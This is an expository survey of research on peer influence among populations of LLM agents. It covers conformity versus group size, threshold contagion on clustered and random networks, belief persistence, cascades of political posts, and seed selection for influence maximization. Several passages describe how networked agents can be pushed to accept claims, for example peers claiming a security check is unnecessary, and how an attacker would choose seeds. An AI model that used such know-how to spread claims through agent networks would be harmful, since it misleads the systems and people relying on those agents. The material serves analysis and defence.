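*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with the same design. Agents chose between the letters k and z, which were swapped at random to cancel out any preference. For most of the models, β fell as the group grew, so large groups could no longer agree and instead split into factions.

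Full agreement requires a higher β than a majority. An agent that sees a unanimous group still picks the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N · e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. The number of dissenters is below one if β is greater than ½ ln N, which is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. By this criterion, the largest group that could fully agree has about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

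In the newer May 2026 experiments, by contrast, β for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while h tended to shrink. Larger groups of these models would therefore get stuck more easily. De Marzo and colleagues suggest that a long list of other agents' opinions outweighs the model's own preference.

Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, repeated the 2024 experiment with six models. Conformity weakened with group size in three older models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, but not in Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek. The older models always followed a majority of three to one, but they stopped responding to slim majorities in long lists. When Itkin added the number of supporters on each side to the prompt, GPT-4o's conformity no longer fell with group size.

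Itkin concludes that the older models had trouble reading the majority off a long list, but GPT-4o's performance did not decline with group size when he asked only which opinion was more common. The 2024 paper likewise found no major decline on simple counting tasks. GPT-4o seems able to find the majority in a long list when asked to, but not reliably when asked which opinion to support. Its tendency to follow a known majority does not depend on group size, so a shared system that displays vote counts would remove whatever protection large groups of older models had.

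Group size is also easy to confuse with the size of the majority. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) kept the group at seven agents and varied how many of them agreed. In one version of the test, Llama 3 70B's conformity fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent when the number of agreeing peers fell from six to three. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) kept the balance of opinions fixed and increased the size of groups of GPT-4o mini agents from 10 to 40. Conformity stayed between 55 and 65 per cent with no clear trend, though the prompt had told most of the agents to fit in.

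Group size can change the outcome even if each agent behaves the same way, because chance matters less in larger groups. Flint and colleagues simulated agents that met in pairs, remembered their last five meetings and earned points for choosing the same word. In small populations either word could win. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word, and that size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000 depending on the model and the words. The favoured word was not always the one that single agents preferred. For one pair of words, Llama 3.1 populations reversed the preference of single agents only if they had at least six members, so a test with two agents would have predicted the wrong result.

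## Agents deciding whether to believe a claim their peers endorse

Many agents have only a few contacts, unlike those in most of the conformity experiments. Clustering should then help complex contagions, in which an agent needs several endorsing peers before it accepts a claim, and slow simple ones, in which one peer is enough. The effect of clustering on a false claim spreading among AI agents therefore depends on how many endorsing peers each agent needs. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured that number in October 2026 and found that it varied enormously within a single model.

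### Why the same network helps one contagion and stops another

Suppose 1,000 agents form a ring, and each is in contact with the two nearest agents on either side. Two adjacent agents start out accepting a claim, and every other agent accepts it once two of its contacts have. The next agent on each side is in contact with both of the first two, so it accepts the claim. The agent after that then has two contacts that accept it, and so on around the ring. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows that two more agents accept the claim at every step until all of them have, which takes 499 steps here.

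If each agent instead has four contacts picked at random from the whole population, the chance that two linked seeds share even one contact is below 1 per cent, so the claim almost always stops with them. If a single believing contact were enough to convince an agent, the claim would reach everyone in about ten steps on the random network, compared with 250 on the ring.

Centola and Macy attribute the difference to the width of bridges, the number of links that connect one neighbourhood to the next. A threshold of two requires a bridge of three links, and on a ring with four contacts per agent the bridges have exactly three. Moving one link to a random place therefore blocks the spread at that point without creating a shortcut, which would take three random links between the same two neighbourhoods. With ten contacts per agent, the bridges have fifteen links and the contagion still needs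 only three, so a moderate number of random links can speed up even a complex contagion.

Centola and Macy give credibility as one reason people need several sources before they believe a claim. One person may have invented a surprising story, but three people who tell the same story probably didn't. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, so ten endorsements from them may be little more evidence than one. An agent that weighs each endorsement as a person would is therefore easy to mislead.

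### When clustering helps

In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) tested the prediction on 1,528 people in an online health community he had built for the study. He gave each person six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and arranged the links either in a clustered lattice or at random. When someone joined a new health forum, their buddies received an email about it. In six paired trials of three weeks each, an average of 54 per cent joined in the clustered networks and 38 per cent in the random ones. Joining also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second email made people significantly more likely to join, and a third had a smaller effect.

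But each network started from a single seed, so the first recruits must have joined after one email. Reinforcement made joining more likely but wasn't necessary.

Even occasional adoption after a single exposure can reverse the prediction. Eckles and colleagues kept the links between immediate neighbours on the ring and replaced the others with random ones. The occasional adoptions slowly lengthen the block of adopters around the seeds. Once the block is long enough, two of its random links probably lead to the same distant agent, which can then start a new block. In a large network of n agents, adoption spreads faster this way than on the original ring if the chance of adopting from one contact is well above 1/√n, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 agents. The proof assumes that adopters rarely change back.

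Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, simulated the whole range between simple and complex contagion. In their model, an agent adopts with probability p₁ per exposure until it has met a certain number of adopters, and with probability p₂ from then on. Random links let more agents hear about a behaviour, while clustered links let more agents hear about it from several contacts. Even under the most favourable settings, clustered networks spread the behaviour to at least 5 per cent more of the population than random networks in only 22 per cent of the combinations of p₁ and p₂. Most of these had p₁ near 0 and p₂ near 1, and Centola's experiment was probably among them.

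The advantage of clustering also shrinks when adopters stay influential for longer. With four contacts per agent, a behaviour can keep spreading on a random network if p₁ is above one third, since each new adopter has three other contacts and must convert one of them on average. If adopters influence their contacts for five steps instead of one, this threshold falls to 8 per cent under the formula of Wan and colleagues. An agent's note in a shared file can influence readers for as long as it stays there. In systems with such notes, clustering should help a claim spread only if agents almost never accept it from a single source.

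### How many peers it takes

Banerjee and Moghaddas first tested how single agents respond to endorsements. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The prompt gave the model a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston and told it how many of its ten peers, from none to all, had accepted the claim. The other peers had "not weighed in", so none of them objected. They calculated the probability of acceptance from the token scores and defined the threshold as the number of endorsing peers at which that probability reaches 50 per cent, interpolating between whole numbers.

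The probability that an agent believed the claim rose in an S-shape, from close to 0 with few endorsing peers to close to 1 with many. The prompt probably contributed to this, because it gave the agent something close to a threshold rule. It described the agent as a reasonable person and added, "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", with an exception for claims that are clearly false.

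Other personas produced different curves. Agents with a credulous persona accepted both plausible and implausible claims after one endorsement, as in a simple contagion. Agents with a sceptical persona never accepted a claim, even when all ten peers endorsed it.

The threshold also depended heavily on how the prompt described the peers. For a plausible claim, it was 3 for professional meteorologists and 9.4 for people known for spreading rumours. Mistral 7B, the second model tested, never reached a 50 per cent chance of believing the rumour-spreaders. With ordinary peers, its threshold was 2.1 for a plausible temperature of 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.

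Banerjee and Moghaddas attribute these differences to coherence, or how well a claim fits what the agent already believes. To test this, they changed the agent's background beliefs while keeping the claim the same. When the prompt mentioned a record heat wave or a cold snap, Qwen needed substantially more endorsements to accept 22°C. In a version about commuting into Boston, news of gridlock lowered the threshold for long journey times and raised it for short ones. The Boston result is the best evidence for coherence, because a general increase in trust or suspicion could not move thresholds in both directions.

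The researchers also argue that plausibility, source and persona act through a single dimension. They measured the threshold for all 27 combinations of three claims, three sources and three personas, and found that one pattern of high and low thresholds across sources and personas explained 98 per cent of the variation.

However, the researchers had first subtracted each claim's average threshold. If plausibility, source and persona were unrelated influences that simply added up, the remaining pattern would be identical for every claim, and one component would explain 100 per cent of the remaining variation. The 98 per cent therefore shows that the influences roughly add up, but it doesn't show that the model combines them into one judgement. Because they roughly add up, an expert source can compensate for a claim's implausibility.

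### Thirty agents on two networks

Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed thirty Qwen agents on networks with an average of six contacts each. About 12 per cent of the agents believed from the start that it would be 36°C the next day. At each of fifteen steps, every undecided agent received a new prompt stating how many of its contacts believed this, scaled to a count out of ten. For example, an agent with three believers among its six contacts read that five of its ten peers had accepted the claim.

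Over 100 runs, an average of 67 per cent of the agents came to believe the claim on the clustered network, compared with 43 per cent on the random one. The averages were 83 and 65 per cent for Mistral, and 62 and 48 per cent for Qwen with a claim about commuting. Individual runs varied widely. If one run were picked at random from each of the two Qwen weather networks, the claim would have spread further on the clustered one a little over two thirds of the time.

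Banerjee and Moghaddas point out that their agents never accepted the claim without endorsements and almost always accepted it with many, which is the situation in which Wan and colleagues expect clustering to help. But p₁ is the chance of accepting the claim with too few endorsements, not with none. Even a small p₁ adds up over repeated decisions, so a 2 per cent chance per step becomes 26 per cent over fifteen steps.

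This may be one reason the claim also spread well beyond its seeds on the random network. Another is the small population. Each agent has six contacts among only 29 others, so even in a random network agents often share contacts, and the contrast with the clustered network is smaller than in the theory.

The result also depends on the researchers' choice of 36°C, a temperature near the point where claims stop catching on. Much more plausible claims would probably take over both networks, and much less plausible ones would fail in both, so clustering affects the outcome only for claims in between.

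### A belief that outlasts its supporters

In another experiment, agents could drop the claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas used a second prompt to tell an agent that it believed the claim and how many of its peers still did, and to ask whether it would maintain or abandon the belief. They gradually raised the share of committed believers from zero to 40 per cent of the population and then lowered it again. Once everyone believed the claim, the consensus survived even when no committed believers remained.

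This is another case of hysteresis, but these agents knew their own previous opinions, whereas the agents of De Marzo and colleagues did not. The difference between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to keep it was largest for the least plausible claim, 45°C. Such a claim is hard to introduce, but agents rarely give it up when all their peers believe it.

The paper describes consensus as far harder to remove than to establish, but its experiment only withdrew support for the claim and never opposed it. At full consensus, every agent read that all its peers still believed the claim, and nobody gave it a reason for doubt. A few committed dissenters or a single thermometer reading might have ended the consensus.

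### Newer models and the missing advantage

The two models in these experiments have 3 and 7 billion parameters, and both are old by October 2026 standards. The claims tested were about weather and commuting, which the agents could not check and had little stake in. The prompt also gave the number of peers who endorsed each claim, which agents in a working system would usually have to infer from messages.

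The advantage of clustering did not reappear with newer models. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) adapted Centola's experiment for sixteen agents with four contacts each, two of which were seeds. They tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3, with five sets of agent profiles per model. The clustered network had more adopters in 25 per cent of runs, the random network had more in 40 per cent, and the rest were ties.

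Clustering can limit the spread of a behaviour, as it did in one run. On both the random and the clustered network, half of the agents that heard from an adopter adopted the behaviour. All fourteen non-seed agents heard about it on the random network, but only eight did on the clustered one, because the four agents connecting the adopters to the rest of the network refused to adopt it. Hearing from more adopters did not make agents more willing to adopt, so clustering reduced reach without adding any reinforcement.

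The models' main problem was not a lack of knowledge about human behaviour. Zheng and colleagues also asked them to predict the results of seven experiments on networks and communication, including this one. The share of correct predictions exceeded the share of wrong ones by 60 percentage points, whereas the difference was 1 point when the models acted as the participants.

Runs with sixteen agents are noisy, and small changes in wording had large effects. Rewording the instructions raised GLM-5.3's score across the benchmark's thirty experiments from 0.22 to 0.59. The study is therefore better evidence that clustering has no reliable advantage than that random networks are superior. The persona could also explain the conflict with Banerjee and Moghaddas. Their agents were explicitly told to follow their peers once enough of them agreed, while Zheng and colleagues gave their agents profiles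 based on the personality, age and education of survey respondents.

### Lower thresholds than people's

In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared LLM agents with people by repeating two experiments in which people had chosen between hypothetical options. In one, 277 people chose between policies for capturing and storing carbon dioxide, and in the other, 284 people chose between messaging apps. For each question, participants could choose one of three options or none. They saw each option's features and the percentage of their friends who supported or used it. For every participant, the researchers created an agent whose prompt gave the same age, education, income and other personal details.

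They estimated each threshold from the choices with this formula:

τ = (U₀ − U_A) / γ

U₀ is the value of keeping things as they are, U_A is the value of the option's own features, and γ is the value added if all friends adopt it rather than none. If someone's current app is worth 2 points more than a new one, and having all their friends on the new one would add 5 points, they switch once 40 per cent of their friends have.

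The table shows the average thresholds and how much friends' choices mattered compared with the other features.

| | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold, carbon policy | 41.2% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Threshold, messaging app | 59.6% | 1.3% | 18.0% |
| Importance of friends, carbon policy | 12.8% | 51.4% | 32.4% |
| Importance of friends, messaging app | 41.4% | 54.0% | 70.0% |

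Both models are old, but a revised version of the paper also reports lower thresholds than people's for GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Four alternative prompts, tested on GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results.

The formula gives an agent a low threshold if friends' choices matter a lot to it, but also if it already likes the option, so a low threshold does not necessarily mean that the agent is conformist. In the policy experiment, friends' choices mattered no more to GPT-5 mini than to people, so its low thresholds there probably reflect a favourable view of the policies. Agents may also underestimate the effort of change. A person who switches apps has to learn the new one and persuade others to follow, while an agent only has to name an option.

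Hitz and colleagues then used the thresholds to simulate spreading on friendship networks from 18 American school communities, with a random 1 per cent of members as seeds. Replacing 20 per cent of the people with GPT-3.5 agents increased average support for the policies by a factor of 1.14 and adoption of the apps by a factor of 2.22. The simulation did not run any language model, and lower thresholds naturally lead to wider spreading in it. The result depends on whether thresholds from hypothetical choices also apply to real interactions between agents and people.

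### A threshold for each claim, source and agent

Granovetter noted that a person's threshold can differ from one riot to another. For LLM agents, thresholds vary so much that a single one per agent is of little use, and each combination of claim, source and agent needs its own. The same Qwen model needed one endorsement, three, or more than nine to be persuaded, or could not be persuaded at all, depending on the source and a few sentences of persona. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) also reports S-shaped responses to peer pressure, with thresholds that depended on the topic, its framing and the agent's initial stance.

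This makes it hard to protect a group of agents by choosing the right network. Sparse random links would contain a claim that needs two endorsements but speed up one that needs only one. The same agents might need two endorsements to believe a rumour but only one to believe an apparent expert report. A useful test of how easily agents are persuaded also has to include the claims and sources they will meet in their work, because agents that are hard to persuade about tomorrow's weather may still readily believe a colleague who reports that a security check is unnecessary.

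## A thousand agents deciding whether to share a post

Banerjee and Moghaddas converted every agent's contacts to a count out of ten when they put their agents on a network. This is harmless only if agents respond to the fraction of their contacts that believe a claim and not to the number. In November 2026, Baumann and Starnini tested this assumption on agents that decided whether to share a political post, and found that it did not hold. They also found that they could predict what a thousand such agents would do by measuring how a single agent responds to the fraction and the number together.

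### When a small seed grows

Their work builds on the model in Watts (2002), *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. Each agent permanently adopts a behaviour once the share of its contacts that have adopted it reaches the agent's threshold. In Granovetter's riot model, the threshold applied to the whole crowd instead.

The model explains how a tiny seed can spread a behaviour through a large network. If links are random and each agent has few of them, an agent next to a seed almost never has a second adopter among its contacts. So at first the behaviour can spread only through agents that adopt after seeing a single adopter. Watts calls these agents vulnerable. With a threshold of 18 per cent, an agent is vulnerable if it has at most five contacts, since one contact in five is 20 per cent and one in six is 17 per cent.

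Suppose everyone has k contacts, and let f(1,k) be the probability that an agent shares a post when one of its contacts has. A new sharer received the post from one contact, so it can pass it on to k − 1 others. The post keeps spreading from a small seed if each new sharer wins more than one further sharer on average:

(k − 1) · f(1,k) > 1

Mistral 7B's f(1,3) was 0.82 for the post on gun rights. In a network where everyone has three contacts, each new sharer would therefore lead an average of 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 others to share the post, and a single sharer would lead to about 140 new ones in the tenth round. For the other three posts, each new sharer would lead an average of at most 2 × 0.23 = 0.46 others to share, and the posts would soon stop spreading.

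If agents differ in how many contacts they have, the condition becomes a sum over all values of k:

Σ (k pₖ / z) · (k − 1) · f(1,k) > 1

Here pₖ is the share of agents with k contacts and z is the average number of contacts. The factor k pₖ / z is the chance that a link leads to an agent with k contacts. It gives more weight to well-connected agents because more links lead to them. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) derives the same condition by checking whether a very small amount of adoption grows or dies out.

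Extra links can help or hinder a cascade. With fewer than about one contact per agent, the network falls into separate pieces, and with too many, hardly any agent responds to a single adopter. For a threshold of 18 per cent, cascades are possible between roughly one and six contacts per agent. Near the upper limit they are rare but very large. When Watts simulated 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 contacts, only one of 1,000 random seeds set off a large cascade, and it reached almost everyone. Someone who tried only a few hundred seeds would probably have concluded that this network was safe.

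### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

In Watts's model an agent adopts when a large enough fraction of its contacts have, whereas in Centola and Macy's examples it adopts when a fixed number have. *Single-Seed Cascades on Clustered Networks* (2015) uses a response function, F(m,k), for the probability that an agent with k contacts adopts when m of them have. F depends only on m/k under a fraction rule and only on m under a count rule. The difference is greatest for hubs. An agent with 100 contacts needs 20 adopters under a 20 per cent threshold but only two under a threshold of two, so hubs adopt much more readily under the count rule.

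Evidence on people is mixed. Baumann and Starnini cite a study of Skype in which users' thresholds, measured as fractions, did not seem to depend on how many contacts they had. But on Twitter, highly connected users were less likely to share any given message, because their attention was divided among more messages.

To find out which rule LLM agents follow, Baumann and Starnini collected 200 answers from Mistral 7B for each pair of m and k values. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Under a fraction rule, the probability would be the same in both cases.

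A fixed count doesn't fit either, because the number of sharers it took to make an agent more likely than not to share rose with the agent's number of contacts. It took about six or seven sharers with 20 contacts, 9 to 15 with 50, and 12 to 18 with 152. This increase is slower than a fraction rule implies.

The full simulation had 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B. A random subset of them, the seeds, had already shared the post. Each time another of its contacts shared the post, an agent that hadn't yet shared it decided again, with no memory of earlier refusals. Agents could not undo a share, and the cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers. Baumann and Starnini used a sparse random network with an average of two contacts per agent, a denser one with an average of five, and a network with hubs, where most agents had three to five contacts but the largest hub had 155.

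The table shows the probability that an agent shares the post after one contact has shared it. It also shows the tipping seed, which is the fraction of agents that must be seeded for the post to reach half of all agents. The tipping seeds are predictions from the measured responses.

| Post | One of two contacts | One of three contacts | Tipping seed, sparse | Tipping seed, denser | Tipping seed, hubs |
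| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| The police should be defunded | 0.69 | 0.23 | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Migration must be limited | 0.41 | 0.20 | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | 0.04 | 0.02 | above 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |

Which post an agent sees matters most when the agent has few contacts. For any of the four posts, an agent with 20 contacts needs between 28 and 34 per cent of them to have shared it before sharing it too. This is why the gun post stands out on the sparse network, where most agents follow only a few accounts.

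Even there, Watts's condition narrowly fails. Across the different numbers of contacts that agents have in the sparse network, each new sharer of the gun post leads an average of 0.79 others to share it, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. The earlier example gave 1.64 because it treated every agent as having exactly three contacts. In the random network, some agents have only one contact and can't pass the post on. Others have four or more, but the 0.79 figure implies that an agent with four contacts shares after a single exposure at most about 15 per cent of the time. A single sharer would therefore usually fail to start a large cascade, but a few initial sharers per hundred agents are enough because some agents then see two sharers.

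Watts found that cascades starting from a random agent are harder to trigger in networks with hubs, because a hub needs many adopting neighbors under a fraction rule. But among the LLM agents, all four posts needed a smaller seed to take over the hub network than to take over the denser random network, which has a similar number of links. The comparison is loose because Watts started from a single agent. Still, the difference probably arose in part because well-connected LLM agents require a lower fraction of their neighbors to adopt.

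### From one agent to a thousand

To get from single decisions to a cascade, Baumann and Starnini first had to account for repeated exposure. An agent with m sharing contacts has made m decisions, unless it shared earlier. The probability that it has shared by then is one minus the probability that it refused every time:

F(m,k) = 1 − (1 − f(1,k)) · (1 − f(2,k)) · … · (1 − f(m,k))

For example, if the probabilities at one, two and three sharers are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, F is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.72.

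The next step is a mean-field theory, which replaces an agent's particular contacts with contacts that have each shared with the same average probability, q. Suppose again that everyone has three contacts and that a share ρ of the agents are seeds. If we follow a link to an agent, that agent has two other contacts that could have persuaded it. Either one or both of them may have shared, so

q = ρ + (1 − ρ) · [2q(1 − q) · F(1,3) + q² · F(2,3)]

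The cascade stops at the smallest q that solves this equation. For simplicity, we assume that an agent always shares once two of its contacts have, so F(2,3) is 1. If 5 per cent of agents are seeds and F(1,3) is 0.23, q is about 0.10 and the post reaches about 13 per cent of agents. If F(1,3) is 0.82 instead, the only possible solution is q = 1, and everyone shares. The general version of the equation averages over agents with different numbers of contacts.

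The theory assumes that the network has few short loops and that well-connected agents aren't especially likely to link to each other. Clustered networks break the first assumption, though *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) extends the calculation to some of them. The theory also assumes that agents never undo their decision and that the order of decisions doesn't affect the outcome.

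The predictions closely matched the full simulations. On the denser random network, the tipping seeds of the four posts ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 per cent in the simulation, against a predicted 5.8 to 21.1 per cent. On the hub network they ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 per cent, somewhat higher than the predicted 4.4 to 13.3 per cent. Baumann and Starnini attribute such deviations to the limited size of the networks. The figure of 1.6 per cent for the gun post on the sparse network can't be confirmed, because the smallest seed simulated was 2 per cent.

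Baumann and Starnini say this agreement is expected. The simulation drew each decision from the probabilities already measured, as in De Marzo and colleagues' test of their conformity curve. The experiment therefore confirms only that the theory works on these networks.

The post on defunding the police spread slightly earlier than its measured response predicts, which shouldn't happen if the cascade and the measurement used the same model and prompt. Small measurement errors are one possible cause, because a cascade amplifies them near its tipping point.

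### What an average curve gets wrong

Earlier studies measured a single curve, which takes much less work. De Marzo and colleagues, for instance, measured their tanh curve in groups where every agent sees all the others. To see what a single curve leaves out, Baumann and Starnini averaged their own curves over the numbers of contacts that agents have in a network, then predicted the cascades again.

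On the hub network, the averaged curve predicted a tipping seed of at most 1 per cent for every post, whereas the correct figures were 4 to 13 per cent. For seeds between the predicted and correct values, the curve predicted that nearly everyone would share, but the cascades would have been small. On the denser random network, the predicted tipping seed was too low by only 1.3 to 3.9 percentage points.

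The error is large on the hub network because the average gives each number of contacts the same weight, however many agents have it. Only 11 per cent of agents there have ten or more contacts, but they account for 94 per cent of the average because their contact counts take so many different values. For the post on limiting migration, the averaged curve reaches a probability of one half when 20 per cent of contacts have shared. Typical agents, with three to five contacts, reach it at 37 to 46 per cent.

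This way of averaging inflates the error. Across all posts and networks, the predicted reach was off by an average of 14 per cent of the population. Weighting each contact number by how many agents have it reduced the error to 9 per cent, and weighting it by how often a link leads to an agent with that many contacts reduced it to 7.6 per cent. For some posts, however, weighting increased the error.

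Baumann and Starnini got even worse results when they gave every agent the response curve of an agent with 155 contacts. Every post took over every network from the smallest seed when they applied the curve to the fraction of contacts sharing the post, but the posts hardly spread at all when they applied it to the number.

To isolate the effect of hubs, they started with a network in which every agent had seven contacts, then gradually moved links towards well-connected agents while keeping the average at seven. The averaged curve had no error at the start, because every agent had the same number of contacts. By the end, its error was 17 to 30 per cent of the population, depending on the post.

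A fixed correction for the shape of the network would not solve this, because the averaged curve predicts too little spreading for the gun post and too much for the others. On the sparse network, it gives an agent that sees one sharer among three contacts a 0.45 probability of sharing the gun post, instead of 0.82, and so misses a large cascade. Near a tipping point, even a small error in the curve can greatly change the predicted size of a cascade. If each extra sharer leads to 0.9 more on average, one extra sharer adds ten in total, including itself.

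### What the measurement costs

Once somebody has measured f(m,k), they can predict the cascade on another network without querying the model again, if the measurement covers the numbers of contacts agents have there. An operator could therefore compare many possible networks before connecting any agents. The theory can also predict what happens if the first sharers are hubs, and which agents' instructions would be most worth changing.

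The measurement took about two million queries per post. In the denser random network, each agent answers at most once per contact, so a full cascade needs at most about 5,000 queries, and two million would be enough to simulate 400 cascades. The measurement is therefore worthwhile mainly for comparing many networks and seeds.

Hubs account for most of the queries, because the number of combinations of m and k grows with the square of the largest number of contacts any agent has. No agent in the two random networks had more than 18 contacts, so about 34,000 queries per post would have been enough for those networks. For hubs, it might work to measure only some contact numbers and estimate the rest, but Baumann and Starnini leave open whether the response is regular enough.

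### Agents that see more than two numbers

Deployed agents see much more than a post and two numbers. Memory is the most direct problem, because the formula for repeated exposure treats every decision as independent. If an agent has a 0.2 probability of sharing at each of three exposures, its probability of sharing at least once is 0.49 when the decisions are independent, but only 0.2 when it remembers its first decision and sticks to it.

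How much an agent's memory of its own earlier answer reduces peer influence depends on the model. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents classify short texts, then showed one agent the other's opposing answer and explanation. They scored influence from 0, if the agent never moved towards the other's answer, to 1, if it always switched. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged whether texts were sarcastic, Llama 3.3 70B's influence on it was 0.13 if Qwen could see its own earlier answer and 0.76 if it couldn't. With the roles reversed, the score was 0.53 whether or not Llama could see its earlier answer.

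Agents also respond to the content of arguments. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the answers and explanations of Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b, so that each model read its own reasoning as if it came from the other. Both still gave more weight to what gpt-oss had written. Counting supporters would miss this, since one contact with a good argument may influence an agent more than several contacts without one.

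Agents' positions can still be predicted when they exchange arguments. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) recorded groups of 32 agents that repeatedly exchanged a position and one reason for it. They fitted an S-shaped response to these discussions, with separate weights for friendly and unfriendly contacts. The fitted rule predicted an agent's next position with 75 to 86 per cent accuracy, on a measure where always predicting no change scores 50 per cent. Given only the opening positions, it predicted later ones with 61 to 77 per cent accuracy. It also worked on kinds of networks that the researchers had not used to fit it.

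But El and colleagues learned the rule from whole groups, so their approach loses the advantage of measuring one agent first. They also found that repeated runs with the same agents, question and network often ended differently. The rule could predict roughly how often each outcome occurs, but not which one a particular group would reach.

Populations that mix models need at least one response curve per model. They may need one for every pairing, because gpt-oss-20b was 17 to 79 per cent less open to influence from other models than from copies of itself, while Llama 3.3 70B was 13 to 27 per cent more open to it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since copies of one model could disagree only about texts on which that model was inconsistent. Laustsen and colleagues also found that influence depended more on the model that read a message than on the one that wrote it, so one curve per reading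 model may be a reasonable start. El and colleagues' rule reached about 80 per cent accuracy in groups that were half GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Changing the format of a prompt can greatly change how agents behave. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with one version of a persona and 23.0 per cent with another that expressed the same strategy in a different format. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same change shifted cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Playing against another agent instead of a fixed strategy amplified the effect for three of the four models but weakened it for DeepSeek V3.2.

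A much smaller change could stop a cascade. If rewording the gun post lowered f(1,3) from 0.82 to 0.49, each new sharer in a network with three contacts per agent would lead an average of 0.98 others to share, instead of 1.64. Baumann and Starnini didn't test other wordings.

How they handled refusals could also matter for more cautious models. If Mistral declined to take a position five times in a row, they decided at random whether the agent shared the post. A post that a model always refused to discuss would therefore have an f of 0.5, exactly on the threshold in a network with three contacts per agent. Counting refusals as decisions not to share would stop it immediately.

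Newer models may not respond to the number of peers as Mistral 7B does. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conformity often changed little between five and ten peers, and that in many cases models chose the peers' answer more often with five than with ten. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a belief curve in Qwen2.5-3B that rose steadily with the number of endorsements, so one model's curve poorly predicts another's.

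Finally, agents gain and lose contacts, which changes both m and k and can take an agent outside the measured range. If the agents have memory, it also matters whether they keep meeting the same contacts. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that remembered their last five meetings and tried to settle on a shared word. For one pair of words, a well-mixed population could not agree on which to use, but agents on a sparse network with fixed links did. Constantly reshuffling the links prevented agreement, even though every agent kept the same number of contacts.

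## Naming games on networks, and which agents matter most

Baumann and Starnini started their cascades from agents picked at random. An attacker would choose more carefully, and so would a defender who can watch only a few agents. Influence maximization theory offers a way to choose, but its guarantee depends on a kind of response to peers that LLM agents often don't show. Simulations of agents that have to agree on a word suggest the simpler rule of starting with the agents that take part in the most interactions.

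### Choosing the best seeds

Kempe and colleagues define the influence of a set of seeds as the expected number of adopters when spreading stops, including the seeds themselves. The problem is to find the set of *k* seeds with the most influence. Trying every set is impractical, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten seeds from 1,000 agents.

They analyse two models of spreading. In the independent cascade model, each new adopter gets one chance to convince each contact, and each link has a fixed probability of success. In the linear threshold model, each agent gives its contacts weights that add up to at most 1. It also draws a random threshold between 0 and 1 and adopts once the combined weight of its adopting contacts reaches that threshold. The random values stand in for the agents' actual thresholds, which the modeller doesn't know.

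In both models, the greedy method of always adding the agent that increases influence the most achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible influence. (Strictly, the guarantee is a tiny bit lower, because simulations can only estimate a set's influence.)

This guarantee rests on diminishing returns, or submodularity. An agent must add at least as much influence to a small set of seeds as to any larger set that contains the small one. Independent cascades meet this condition. Suppose we choose at random, in advance, which links would succeed. Each seed then reaches a fixed group of agents, and a new seed adds only the agents that the earlier seeds don't reach. Having more earlier seeds can't increase the number it adds. This holds for every random outcome, so it also holds on average.

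The 63 per cent guarantee follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the best ten seeds would reach 100 agents, and the gap is the difference between 100 and the number reached by the seeds chosen so far. Adding all ten of the best seeds to those already chosen would reach at least 100 agents and close the gap. With diminishing returns, the ten seeds' separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them would close a tenth or more of the gap by itself. The greedy method picks a seed at least as good as that one, so each pick leaves at most 0.9 of the previous gap. After ten picks, at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the original gap remains, so the greedy seeds reach at least 65 agents. For larger numbers of seeds, the guaranteed share falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

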